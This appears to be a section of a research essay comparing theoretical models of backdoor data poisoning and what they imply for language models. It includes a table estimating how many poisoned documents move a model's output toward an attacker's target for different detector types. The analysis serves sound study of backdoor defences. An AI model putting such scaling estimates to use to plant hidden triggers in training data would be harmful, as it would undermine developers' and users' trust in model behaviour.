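Seddik and Seddik's paper states that triggers in high-variance directions are easier for an attacker, but its mathematics contradicts this. Its definition of trigger strength makes the required α proportional to s, which agrees with Flynn and colleagues. The main tests place the trigger in the direction of greatest clean variation, to imitate an attacker who hides it in the noise. By the paper's formula, that direction requires the largest α.

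The formula of Flynn and colleagues adds something that the earlier calculation left out. If the trigger direction and the class difference are separate axes of the data, the output on a triggered input moves by an amount proportional to

φα² / (φα² + K(λ + τs²))

Here φ is the poisoned share of the whole dataset, λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and K and τ are positive numbers that hardly depend on φ when poison is rare. Clean variation and the penalty both limit the backdoor. If both are zero, φ drops out of the formula, but if only the clean variation is zero, φ still matters, because the penalty is added to the average loss and so its total effect grows with the number of examples. Weight decay in language models raises the same difficulty.

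Flynn and colleagues varied the trigger's strength in the training data and held it fixed at test time. As the training strength increased, attack success rose, peaked and then fell. It fell because a model can classify examples with a very strong trigger using only a small weight in the trigger's direction, and that weight has little effect on a weaker trigger at test time. This does not contradict Seddik and Seddik, who use the same strength in training and testing. The result has little bearing on a fixed string, which is also the same in both.

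Accuracy on clean images, however, kept rising as the training trigger got stronger. Poisoned examples with a strong trigger are easy to separate from the rest, so the classifier can fit them with less distortion in how it handles ordinary inputs. A rare trigger string may leave a language model's ordinary behaviour intact for a similar reason.

### Detectors that ignore clean data

Feature learning helps the attacker in the quadratic neuron because squaring exaggerates the difference between a triggered input and an ordinary one. A triggered input at ten standard deviations produces 10 times the typical clean response from a linear detector and about 100 times from a squared one. Clean data still limits the squared detector, but less than it limits the linear one.

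Networks with many layers can build sharper detectors. Consider one that outputs 1 if the value in the trigger direction exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. Neither paper analyses this case, but the calculation above extends to it easily. Clean points below the threshold get an output of 0 and have no effect on the detector's weight. If c clean points lie above the threshold, the fraction becomes

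k / (k + c)

which is exactly the formula for the table. A lookup table with one row for the trigger is, in effect, a network with a perfectly sharp detector.

The next table gives order-of-magnitude estimates of how many poisoned documents would move the output 90% of the way to the target. It assumes that each document counts as one example of 1,680 tokens, that the trigger lies ten standard deviations from the clean average, and that clean documents follow a Gaussian distribution.

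| Detector | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 640,000 | 14 million |
| Squared | 13,000 | 280,000 |
| On or off, threshold at five standard deviations | 18 | 400 |

The number in every row grows about 22-fold, in proportion to the corpus. But the numbers fall so steeply from row to row that this growth stops mattering once the detector is sharp enough. With a threshold of seven standard deviations, even the larger corpus would probably contain no clean document above it. The number of poisoned documents needed would then depend on how quickly training builds the detector, which none of these formulas describe.

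Learned features could explain a near-constant count of poisoned documents, but only if they become much sharper than a squared response. The Gaussian assumption may also make a sharp detector look better than it would be on real text. Real text has many rare and peculiar strings, so more clean documents may lie far out in the trigger direction than a Gaussian predicts.

### Spare capacity and strong features

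Two earlier theories address the same question without assuming Gaussian data. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, by Manoj and Blum, presents one, in which an attack needs spare memorisation capacity. If that capacity is at least k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own way of altering the input. Manoj and Blum describe a backdoored model as two classifiers learned in one.

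If clean data doesn't vary in some direction, a linear classifier's weight in that direction has no effect on clean inputs, so a backdoor can use it. Each additional unused direction leaves room for another backdoor. If clean points vary in every direction, as in the Gaussian clouds of the solvable models, any change to the linear boundary changes the labels of some clean points, so there is no spare capacity for a backdoor.

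Manoj and Blum's theorem rules out attacks at zero capacity, yet Seddik and Seddik find some there that succeed on more than 90% of triggered inputs. Both can be right because the Gaussian attacks change a few clean answers and miss some triggered inputs, while the capacity definition allows neither error.

The capacity theory gives a yes-or-no answer about whether the attack can succeed, while in the Gaussian models the attack becomes gradually harder as clean data occupies more of the trigger's direction. The Gaussian models are more useful for understanding dilution, because a language model's clean text probably occupies that direction only partly.

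According to Seddik and Seddik, Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues argued in 2023 that a backdoor is a strong spurious feature, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the real task. A trigger is such a pattern because every poisoned example pairs it with the attacker's label. On this view, a model learns the trigger the same way it learns any other predictive pattern, and a trigger that never appears in clean data predicts the label about as reliably as any pattern can.

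The idea alone does not predict how many examples are enough. Seddik and Seddik note that neither this work nor Manoj and Blum's gives the trade-off between poison share and trigger strength. Their own formulas do give one, and in them the trigger's strength as a clue is its size relative to the variation in clean data, weighted by how often it appears.

### From two classes to the next token

The balance between poisoned examples and clean examples that activate the same detector is the part most likely to carry over to language models, because it does not depend on there being two classes. In a language model, the value in the trigger direction would be an internal activity that the trigger string produces, and clean text would vary in that direction whenever it contained similar brackets, capitals or unusual words. The counterexamples that raised the requirement for Bowers and colleagues'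 safety classifier had a similar effect, since near-triggers activate part of the same detector.

Trigger strength is harder to translate to text. An attacker on an image classifier can make a patch brighter, but a string is either in the text or not. Its strength depends on how the network represents it, which may change during training and with model size. The exponents −1/2 and −1/4 therefore do not convert directly into a number of documents. If the string's representation stayed the same, both versions would require poisoning a fixed share of the documents.

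A backdoor in these classifiers has to move a triggered input across a single boundary, whereas a gibberish backdoor in a language model has to change the probabilities of tens of thousands of possible tokens at hundreds of positions in each poisoned document. Flynn and colleagues leave problems with more than two classes, and networks that learn their own features, to future work.

More seriously, both theories describe weights that minimise the training loss, but pretraining stops well before a language model has fully learned every rare pattern. Without clean variation or a penalty on weights, the formulas, like the table, wrongly imply that one poisoned example is enough. Seddik and Seddik leave training on a finite sample to future work. Flynn and colleagues include finite samples but study the minimum of the loss, not the steps that lead to it. So neither theory can explain the threshold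 between 100 and 250 documents.

The theories suggest a measurement that would not require new pretraining runs. Researchers could take saved checkpoints of a backdoored model, find the internal direction that separates triggered from untriggered text, and record how much millions of clean documents vary along it. If almost none came near the triggered values, clean text would have little effect on the trigger detector, which is the assumption behind the rare-trigger argument. If clean documents were spread widely along that direction and the backdoor still survived, something other than the absence of contrary examples would have to explain its survival.
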